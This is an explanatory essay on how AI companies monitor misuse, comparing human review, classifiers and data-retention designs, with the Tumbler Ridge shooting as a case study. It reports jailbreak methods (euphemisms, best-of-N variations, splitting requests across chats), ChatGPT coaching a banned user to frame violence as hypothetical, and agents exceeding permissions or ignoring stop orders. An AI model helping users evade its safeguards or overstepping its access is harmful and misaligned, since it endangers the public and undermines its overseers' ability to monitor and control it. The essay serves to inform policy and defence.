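Anthropic did something similar in 2026, after finding that its biological-weapons filters had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had a model read the human side of about 133 million exchanges and flag high-risk transcripts. The model flagged 1,197. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

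The search was possible only because Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so the reviewers' queue was empty. Reviewers can't tell from an empty queue whether users are behaving well or the monitoring has stopped. Without the transcripts, Anthropic could have fixed the setting but not found out what had happened in those eleven months.

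People also recognise misuse that is new to a classifier. Testers attacking Anthropic's earlier filters got the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", according to Cunningham and colleagues. A classifier that read only the answer missed this. Anthropic replaced it with one that reads the question and answer together, and the rate of serious breaches found by testers fell by more than half. Because the trick came from testers, Anthropic learned about it without reading customers' conversations. This is an encouraging precedent for machine-only access, though testers can only try attacks they think of.

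Appeals are harder to automate. If the same classifier rereads the same conversation, it will usually repeat its mistake. A person can consider new evidence, such as a letter confirming that the account belongs to a doctor on a poisons ward. But human review can require a large staff. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). At five minutes per account, reviewing them all would take about 80 full-time reviewers, working every day of the week.

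Finally, reviewers' decisions provide labels for training classifiers. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which works from the written policy alone. Without new labels, a classifier gradually becomes less accurate as users and attackers change their behavior. But labels don't have to come from private conversations. Anthropic trained its weapons filters on artificial examples generated from written rules, and Cunningham and colleagues set some alarm thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Reviewing alerts also yields no labels for misuse that never raised an alert.

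Developers of some tools still expect users to check the results. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that organisations can get OpenAI's image classifier only if they have a way to review flagged material and report it.

### How reliable are the reviewers?

The case for human review depends on reviewers being right, or at least making different mistakes from the software. Research on human judgement gives several reasons to doubt this.

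Reviewers disagree. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) had about ten people judge whether each of many thousands of comments by Wikipedia editors contained a personal attack. Their agreement was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A user with a borderline comment might therefore be banned or cleared depending on who reviews it. Deciding whether someone is planning violence is probably harder than recognising an insult.

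People also miss rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task resembling baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Reviewing text differs from screening luggage, but suppose reviewers miss real misuse at the same rates as luggage screeners miss their targets. If they read all 10,095 alerts from one classifier, where about 1% are real, they find about 66 of the 95 real cases. If they read only the 190 alerts that a second, independent classifier also flags, where about half are real, they find about 84 of the remaining 90. They catch more cases while reading less than 2% as many alerts. An operator that wants good human review should therefore start by giving reviewers fewer alerts, which also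 exposes fewer private conversations.

People also sometimes accept an automated system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% of scans right when the suggested rating was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A reviewer who sees "self-harm, high severity" above the overdose notes might likewise start by assuming something is wrong. The reviewer's errors would then be correlated with the classifier's, making the review less useful, just as a second classifier is less useful when it is similar to the first.

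Operators can lessen this effect by hiding the severity score until the reviewer has reached a view, or by mixing in conversations that raised no alert. They can do less to protect reviewers from the psychological effects of the work. Rodriguez and colleagues say one benefit of automated image detection is that it spares investigators some of the psychological harm of viewing abuse in bulk.

Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell from the text whether a threat is serious. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a user who told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police four days later. He told a newspaper that he had been joking, and as of early September nobody had arrested or charged him. The report may have been a false alarm that no reviewer could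 have ruled out from the conversation, but if he was serious, four days was a long time to wait.

### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known failure of this kind of monitoring involved both software and people. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. She then killed five children and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 people were injured.

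OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation and closed the account. But they did not see "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral, so the company did not tell the police.

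*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that the software had flagged her conversations several times and that OpenAI employees debated a referral. Some safety staff wanted to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company learned of this account only after the police made her name public. In September 2026, Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones reported on what both accounts contained. She had told ChatGPT about the ban, and it had explained why the content was flagged and advised presenting violent material as fictional or hypothetical. In one exchange, ChatGPT refused to describe an attack on a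 campus, then did so once she added "hypothetically". On the day of the shooting, she asked about the timing of past school attacks. Follman told Vennavally-Rao that OpenAI would not say whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

The software and the reviewers failed at different points. On the first account, the software picked out a dangerous person from among hundreds of millions of users, but people who could read her conversations decided against calling the police. More access might not have changed that decision, because the rule required signs of an imminent plan and the reviewers found none. On the second account, the software seems to have failed, since the system meant to recognise a returning user did not.

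Human review did make a difference inside OpenAI. If staff had seen only "violence, high severity", nobody could have made an informed case for calling the police, and the argument inside the company might never have taken place. Keeping the content also mattered, because it let OpenAI reassess past decisions. O'Leary's letter states that under its revised rules OpenAI would refer the first account if it found it today, a judgement the company could make only because it still knew what the account contained. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year. An operator with zero retention could not have reconsidered any messages it had not kept.

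OpenAI had already begun to revise its referral rules. Reviewers no longer need to see a target, a method and a time before treating a threat as serious, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds its software uses. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the authorities. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

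It is hard to judge from one terrible case whether the new rules are better, because looser rules also produce more false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 users who write as Van Rootselaar did goes on to attack someone. For every attacker, reporting them all would also send the police to 999 people who were not going to hurt anybody, some of them ill or writing fiction. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). To judge the rules, we would need to know how many accounts the reviewers considered and what the police found. Some of this might appear in the Community Safety Report that OpenAI has promised for 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

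### When the law requires a person

European law sometimes entitles people to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a company or public body bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. The conditions are stricter if the decision relies on health data.

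Article 22 may or may not cover a false alert about the overdose notes, depending on whom the alert affects and how seriously. The article protects individuals, not organisations, so the hospital has no claim. A doctor who loses access to a writing tool for a day has probably not suffered a significant effect, but someone who loses their livelihood has. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement Uber cited was little more than symbolic. An automatic report that led the police to question the patient would probably qualify too.

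Adding an employee who approves whatever the software recommends does not necessarily avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A safety signal that an operator's staff nearly always act on looks similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight, but it gives individuals no right to a human decision. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, as the radiologists did.

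The duty covers only uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain systems for hiring, credit and policing. It probably doesn't cover an AI company's own misuse classifier. But the system might count as high-risk if the hospital used the alerts to evaluate its doctors' conduct, because the list includes software intended for monitoring workers' behaviour.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied Article 14 to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty already applies to the listed uses unless the postponement has taken effect, so an operator has to confirm which timetable governs its product.

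The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms above a certain size to let users complain about decisions such as suspensions, and bars the platforms from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. Anthropic says some features of Claude's consumer service fall under the Act.

None of these laws requires a person to read every alert, so an operator could lawfully let software do most of the monitoring. But when someone objects to a decision, European data protection authorities' guidance on Article 22 is that the reviewer should have the authority to change it and should consider all the relevant data. A category and a severity can hardly count as all the relevant data. If the operator's staff can't read the conversation, the person appealing has to hand it over. For the doctor, that would mean showing a patient's overdose notes to a stranger to get an account back.

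## Who reads the evidence of misuse at AI companies?

A classifier that judges one request at a time can raise a false alert about the overdose notes, and it can miss real attacks in which each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Software that screens each request and then discards it has no record of the first 299 attempts when it judges the 300th.

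Attackers can also split a task across conversations. Axios quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together the questions suggest a planned break-in, although a hospital's own security team might ask both in a normal week. Context can also clear a user. A month of discharge summaries from the same account would show that the overdose notes were not part of a poisoning plot.

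Software that looks for patterns over time has to store something, but it may not need the text. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. Suppose a classifier flags one in 1,000 of a hospital's ordinary requests and 5% of an attacker's variations. A hospital that sends 2,000 requests a month would normally produce about two flags. An attack with 300 variations would add about 15, which would stand out without any stored text. But if neither question in Houze's example raises a flag, the software can connect them only with the questions themselves or a detailed description of them. In 2026, AI companies and their customers argued about where to keep that material and who could read it.

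### From June to November 2026

On 2 April, Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. On 9 June, it began requiring prompts and responses for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days. The first models covered were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same model with more safeguards. The rule affected businesses that had arranged zero retention, but changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

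By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read these stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access leaves a log entry that they cannot alter or suppress. Software deletes each conversation after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. As with the emergency access described earlier, the value of this arrangement depends on how rarely reviewers use it, but the policy gives no figures for that.

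Many regulated businesses objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data conflicted with privacy rules, including the GDPR. The GDPR does not forbid storage outright, so the practical objections seem stronger. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes some of them. A business that lets another company hold its data has to notify its customers and change its contracts. Strict rules may also limit who can see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among the people permitted.

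In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. But it called the rule "essential" against attacks that span multiple requests.

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing for eligible business customers. It agreed that serious risks may show only across several interactions, and added the example of an AI agent that continues after its user has told it to stop. But it argued that software could look for such patterns without any OpenAI employee reading the text. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who thinks Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the details of the case and the provider to keep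 the alert.

That difference shrank within two weeks. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, where only software reviews them on Anthropic's behalf. More than 100 customers contributed to the design, including eight members of a body for large US financial institutions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that, according to the body's chief executive, the eight defined who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data. On 24 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system had entered public beta. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else.

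Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention, waiving for them a safeguard it had called essential a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits most of these customers to their own internal business applications, which keeps out many strangers who might misuse the models. Still, the waiver suggests that Anthropic thought it could tolerate the risk from selected businesses for a few months.

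OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that month. Its developer documentation now refers customers to an appendix of the paper, and a separate implementation guide describes the storage and the keys. But neither the August announcement nor the data-retention documentation gives the figures an outsider would need to judge the system, such as how often its alerts are wrong or how many attacks it misses.

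### How the designs compare

Convective explains that when a classifier refers an exchange for further review, or a sampling rule picks it, Private Safety Processing encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is. If the customer also manages its own key, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record. A hospital that chose "zero retention" may be surprised to find up to a month of flagged and sampled conversations in its own account.

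EFS also puts the text in the customer's storage. When EFS's software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a case contains neither prompts nor responses, so the hospital's security team would look up the conversations in its own records. Customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a business that says it uses EFS may have switched on only one.

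Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a different compromise through Amazon Bedrock, where it sells access to many companies' models. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting called "aws_review", under which AWS stores the content for up to 30 days and its own staff may read it. AWS does this because Anthropic makes human review a condition of using the Fable models, but it does not pass the content to Anthropic. Customers have to choose the setting themselves. Otherwise, their requests to these models fail, unless AWS has approved the customer for zero retention. The arrangement suits a hospital that already keeps its records with AWS, since no new company sees them, but not one that objects to any outsider reading them.

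Meta went furthest with Incognito Chat, which lets consumers talk to its AI assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. The model runs in a secure enclave, an outside relay hides the user's internet address, and the software discards each request after answering it. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, a largely favourable commentary, notes that Meta's briefing to reporters mentioned only safeguards inside the model, which can refuse a question or steer the conversation elsewhere. Meta described no human review or alerts. The claim that Meta cannot read the chats is subject to the limits of enclaves discussed earlier. The commentary adds that the connections between the GPUs are not yet encrypted and that outside researchers still have too little access to the software.

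| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Bedrock with AWS review | EFS with all options on | Private Safety Processing with zero retention | Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic, when customers buy from it directly | AWS | The customer | The customer | Nobody, unless the user saves it |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic; eligible customers can add their own | AWS can decrypt the content for review | The customer | The customer, if it manages its own key | The enclave, while it processes the request |
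| What an alert contains | A flag on a conversation that reviewers can open | AWS's retention terms do not specify | A case without prompts or responses, for the customer | Category and severity for OpenAI; the full alert for the customer | Meta has described no alerts |
| Who may read the conversation | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | AWS reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff | The user |
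| Who decides on enforcement | Anthropic | AWS's retention terms do not specify | The customer deals with its users; Anthropic can restrict the service | OpenAI, using the alert; the customer deals with its users | The model can refuse to answer |
| How a customer appeals | The retention policy sets out no procedure, but reviewers can reread the text | AWS's retention terms set out no procedure | The announcement sets out no procedure, but the customer has the text | It can share relevant text with OpenAI | The user can only rephrase the question |

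### Exceptions in the terms

These promises have exceptions. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after telling them in writing. It may then store the customer's content on its own servers in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it, an arrangement formerly called "Eyes Off". It may also impose "Safety Retention", which lets its staff read whatever the classifiers flag, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. This seems a sensible compromise, because OpenAI can read the conversations of a few suspicious customers while leaving everyone else's closed. However, the written notice also warns customers who are guilty of misuse.

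Anthropic's terms are harder to reconcile. Anthropic says in its developer documentation that it may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention. But Pogorelec reports that, under EFS, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the content has reached the customer's storage. Both statements can be true only if Anthropic exempts EFS customers from the two-year rule or copies flagged content before the transfer. A hospital should have its contract specify which applies.

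Some features also fall outside EFS. For instance, if the hospital asked Claude to run a program on a spreadsheet of overdose cases, the data could stay in a container on Anthropic's systems for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its software to block such requests.

The clearest exception concerns images of child sexual abuse. US law requires providers to report apparent abuse images that they become aware of, but does not require them to search for such images. OpenAI chooses to scan the images and files that customers submit. It keeps possible abuse images for a person to check even under zero retention, and Private Safety Processing does not change that. There is good reason to have a person check, since a false report could lead the police to investigate an innocent person. But the exception also covers every image that the classifier mistakes for abuse. If a paediatrician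 uploads a photograph of a child's injuries, a stranger may view it despite a contractual promise to the contrary.

OpenAI cannot leave the problem to its customers, although its *CSAM guidance* makes developers responsible for ensuring that their users obey the law. The problem has not arisen in the same form for Incognito Chat, because it handles only text for now.

### Thieves and rogue employees

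A thief might steal the hospital's access key and use the assistant to plan attacks on other companies. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, and argues that it could hardly detect such theft without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Pogorelec describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, taken from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

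Alerting the hospital works well here because its staff can see at once that no doctor would ask for help breaking into a bank, and they can cancel the key without shutting down the assistant for the whole hospital. A provider that sees only a category and a severity might not be able to tell a thief from an authorised security test. But the hospital has to read its alerts. If one arrives over the weekend and nobody looks until Monday, the thief can keep using the key until then. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI also gets a signal and could suspend the account in the meantime. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers could read the conversations and recognise the attack, as AWS's reviewers could on Bedrock.

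A thief who has also broken into the hospital's cloud account could delete the alerts and the stored conversations. The hospital can guard against this by keeping the alerts in a separate account, but many small customers will not bother.

Suppose a pharmacist at the hospital asks the assistant over several weeks which drugs are hardest to detect after death. The hospital is again the best recipient of the alert, because it can check the pharmacist's duties, talk to colleagues and take away access to the drug cupboard. An AI company can close the pharmacist's account or call the police, but it knows much less about the situation. Businesses already monitor their employees for such risks, and those Anthropic consulted wanted their own staff to review the flags. Anthropic accepted that human review still adds value, so EFS mostly keeps that review but moves it from Anthropic's staff to the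 customer's.

This fails if the pharmacist is friendly with the person who receives the alerts, or is that person. Sending a copy to a second team would help. A store of staff conversations also gives insiders something new to snoop through. A month of colleagues' questions to an AI assistant might be as tempting as the patient records that the 444 hospital employees opened. Excluding the AI company's staff doesn't stop hospital insiders from snooping, so the hospital needs its own access controls and logs for the store.

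Incognito Chat would not help in either case, because it produces no alerts and its anonymous routing is meant to stop Meta from linking a request to an identified user. This matters less for a consumer product than for a hospital, which should not run its assistant this way.

### AI agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages, to complete a task. A hospital might use one to book appointments. If the agent exploits a flaw in the records system to open files it has no permission to see, somebody needs to stop it, even though no one at the hospital has done anything wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

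The hospital knows what it told the agent to do, so it is well placed to judge whether the agent went too far, and it can switch the agent off. Both EFS and Private Safety Processing send it the alert it needs. But the hospital cannot repair the model. If the same fault appears once at each of 200 customers, each customer sees a single odd incident, while a developer that could see all 200 would recognise a fault in its model. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would at least notice 200 signals in the same category, even if it had to ask customers for the details. Under EFS, Anthropic would depend much more on customers choosing to report what they found, unless it receives copies of the cases, which its announcement does not mention.

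The 30-day rule is better for finding faults of this kind, because Anthropic's reviewers can compare flagged conversations from many customers. Bedrock's version is weaker, because AWS's reviewers see the text but the people who trained the model do not. Customers could partly make up for this by agreeing in advance to share reports of incidents involving agents with Anthropic, with patients' details removed. Many hospitals might be willing, because such a report embarrasses the developer more than the customer, unlike a report about an employee.

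### When the customer is the attacker

The customer may be the one misusing the model. Suppose the "hospital" is a shell company that criminals set up to develop attack software. An EFS alert then goes to the criminals. It doesn't stop them, and they learn from it which behaviour the software detected, so they can change their approach and see whether the alerts end.

Anthropic keeps some powers over such a customer. Under the interim zero-retention arrangement, its real-time classifiers still screen all traffic, its enforcement systems still apply, and it can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. Anthropic is unlikely to give up those powers under the permanent version. But real-time classifiers mostly judge one request at a time, and Anthropic introduced retention because that was not enough. If the evidence from many requests goes only to the customer, Anthropic is in much the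 same position against a malicious customer as it was before June. On Bedrock and on Google's own managed service, the cloud provider operates EFS, so Anthropic is another step removed from the evidence.

Private Safety Processing does better because it gives OpenAI its own signal. OpenAI can suspend the shell company based on "cyberattack, high severity", even if the company's managers insist that nothing is wrong. It cannot easily check their excuse, though, because the customer chooses what to share in an appeal, and a criminal would leave out anything incriminating. If the customer had deleted the stored records, OpenAI's index would at least point to records that no longer existed, which would be suspicious. OpenAI could then refuse to restore the account until it had seen the text.

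The case for the 30-day rule is strongest here because reviewers at Anthropic, or at AWS for Bedrock, can read the flagged conversations without asking the suspected customer. The companies would not have to rely on the customer's honesty or suspend a legitimate security firm merely because its work resembles an attack.

How much this matters depends on who gets zero retention. Both companies decide which customers are eligible, and a large bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers. The risk is greater when the customer is a software company that builds a product on the model and sells it to thousands of others. The software company gets the alerts, but the attacker may be one of its customers, whom it may not have vetted and may be reluctant to lose. Attackers can also spread their work across several businesses' accounts, leaving only part of the evidence in each business's storage. Neither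 OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one says whether the software compares one customer's records with another's.

In Incognito Chat, the user is the only customer, so alerting the customer would be pointless when the user is the danger. The commentary on Meta's system nevertheless argues that Meta was right to leave out alerts to reviewers, mainly because users could never know in advance which messages a classifier would send out of the enclave. Someone worried about a symptom or a drug interaction might keep quiet to avoid being flagged, and flagged text held outside the enclave would again be open to insiders, thieves and subpoenas. It also argues that alerts would probably add little protection, since attackers can trick a classifier much as they trick a model's own safeguards.

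The point about uncertainty is persuasive, especially for medical questions, but the argument that classifiers add little is weaker. Getting past one refusal is easier than getting past a refusal and a separate system that notices repeated attempts, and Anthropic's filters catch attacks that the model alone would miss. In the Tumbler Ridge case, reviewers also had a chance to call the police, although they did not take it. Nobody would have had that chance in a system like Meta's. Losing it may be acceptable for a consumer assistant that answers health questions, but would be much harder to defend for a model that can carry out cyberattacks by itself.

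### When a court asks for the chats

Stored conversations can also reach people whom neither the provider nor the customer chose. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output from chats that users had deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced its articles. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. In November, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, although very few of the people in them had anything to do with the dispute. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

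OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect business customers with zero retention, because it was not storing their chats. This gives customers a practical reason to prefer zero retention even if they trust every employee of the provider. Under the 30-day rule, a court could also order Anthropic to keep conversations past their deletion date, and Anthropic's policy makes an exception for legal requirements. The reviewers' log would record who inside the company read the conversations, but it would not restrict the opposing lawyers.

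Customer-held storage changes who has to answer the demand. If the hospital has the only copy and the only usable key, a court that wants the overdose notes must go to the hospital, which knows what the notes are and can argue that they should stay confidential. OpenAI could hand over its index and alerts, but those contain no text. Gogia remarked that zero retention moves the forensic burden elsewhere. Legal costs move too, and a small clinic may be less able than OpenAI to fight a broad demand.

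Incognito Chat leaves the least for a court to demand. If a court ordered Meta to preserve chats, Meta would have none unless it changed its software. Users could save their own copies, though, and a court might ask them for those. A hospital is less free to keep no records. If the overdose patient's family sued over a discharge summary, the hospital would have to preserve the conversations that produced the summary instead of deleting them after 30 days.

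## Can a model be trained safely on data nobody has read?

AI companies also pay people to go through users' data so that models can learn from it. When journalists exposed voice assistant makers' use of contractors in 2019, they reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard extremely sensitive information from Siri users, and that Microsoft's often heard children whose Xbox consoles had started listening by accident (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

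By 2025, reviewers were reading chatbot conversations too. Four contract workers told Business Insider that people gave Meta's AI their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and sometimes sent it explicit photographs. They said such details were left unredacted more often in Meta's projects than in similar projects for other companies. Meta said it limits the personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle it.

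In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya, had reviewed intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Wearers had to opt in before Meta could use their footage for training, but the people they filmed had no such choice. The overdose notes raise the same problem, because a doctor who agrees to share conversations is also sharing the patient's secrets.

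The material can also harm the people who read it. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Sama workers had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI so that software could learn to filter it, and that one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Meta ended its contract with Sama after the glasses story, leaving 1,108 workers with six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Yet the public learned what the glasses were recording because these workers had seen it. If software alone had processed the footage, Meta could have collected just as much of it without anyone able to tell a journalist.

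### Masking personal details

One alternative is to remove personal details before training. OpenAI (2025) describes Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and masks names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details. It is meant to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details, so that the model can still learn public facts.

In the overdose notes, such a tool would mask the patient's name but probably leave the drug, the number of tablets and the failing marriage, and a neighbour might recognise the patient from those. Any filter also misses some names and removes some words it should keep. One that caught 99% of a million names would leave 10,000 in the data, while an overly broad one might remove "Parkinson" from "Parkinson's disease". Masking alone also doesn't stop staff from reading the original text, which exists until somebody deletes it.

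### Training without collecting the data

Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, leaves the raw data on people's devices:

1. A server sends the current model to a group of devices.
2. Each device trains the model briefly on its own data.
3. Each device sends back an update, which lists the changes to the model's numbers but contains none of the text.
4. The server averages the updates, adjusts the model and starts again with another group.

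Google has trained models this way for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Training one Japanese model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round.

An update can still give away what is in the data. If one phone's update makes a rare surname much more likely to follow "Dear", somebody has probably typed that name. Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. Suppose three phones have updates of 4, 7 and 1. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the first and second phones share 50, the first and third share 30, and the second and third share 20, the server receives:

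- 4 + 50 + 30 = 84 from the first phone;
- 7 − 50 + 20 = −23 from the second;
- 1 − 30 − 20 = −49 from the third.

When the server adds these up, the secret numbers cancel and leave 12, the correct total. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so each message on its own looks meaningless.

This arrangement limits models to a size that phones can train, and phone owners cannot check what Google's servers do with the total. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's replacement, in which phones upload encrypted training data and the training happens inside secure enclaves. Before uploading, each phone checks a policy that names the only programs allowed to process the data. The policy appears in a public transparency log, along with the source code of the training program. Staff receive only what that program releases. More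 data leaves the phone than before, but outsiders can check much more of what happens to it, although the weaknesses in enclave hardware described earlier still apply.

### How much does differential privacy allow?

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so the overdose notes could leak out of a finished model even if nobody had read them. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result or trained model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular patient's data, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

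Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one patient's data can raise the probability of any training outcome to at most e^ε (where ε is epsilon) times what it was, plus a tiny allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy. To meet this limit, developers usually cap the size of each patient's contribution and add enough random noise to hide it.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that the patient's notes were in the training data, and then studies the model. Ignoring δ, the model can multiply the insurer's odds by at most e^ε. If ε is 2, odds of 1 to 99 become at most 7.4 to 99, which is a probability of 6.9%. Other values allow very different results:

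| ε | Largest increase in the odds | A 1% suspicion can become at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| 4.7 | 110 times | 53% |
| 8.3 | 4,000 times | 98% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.6% |

Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) calls a differential privacy guarantee strong when ε is 1 and reasonable when it is 10. In the worst case, a "reasonable" guarantee could still let someone who already knows everything else in the dataset become nearly certain about one person's data. Known attacks usually reveal far less, but the guarantee only limits the worst case. An operator that advertises differential privacy without giving ε has therefore promised very little.

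Daly and colleagues tested an English Gboard model trained in enclaves against the one then in use, with 3.5 million devices in each group. They found no meaningful difference in typing speed or in how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. The new model's privacy budget was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the old one, both measured in zCDP, which is related to the more common ε. A standard conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), where ρ is the zCDP figure, gives an ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old, if δ is one in ten billion. Training also took three weeks instead of two months.

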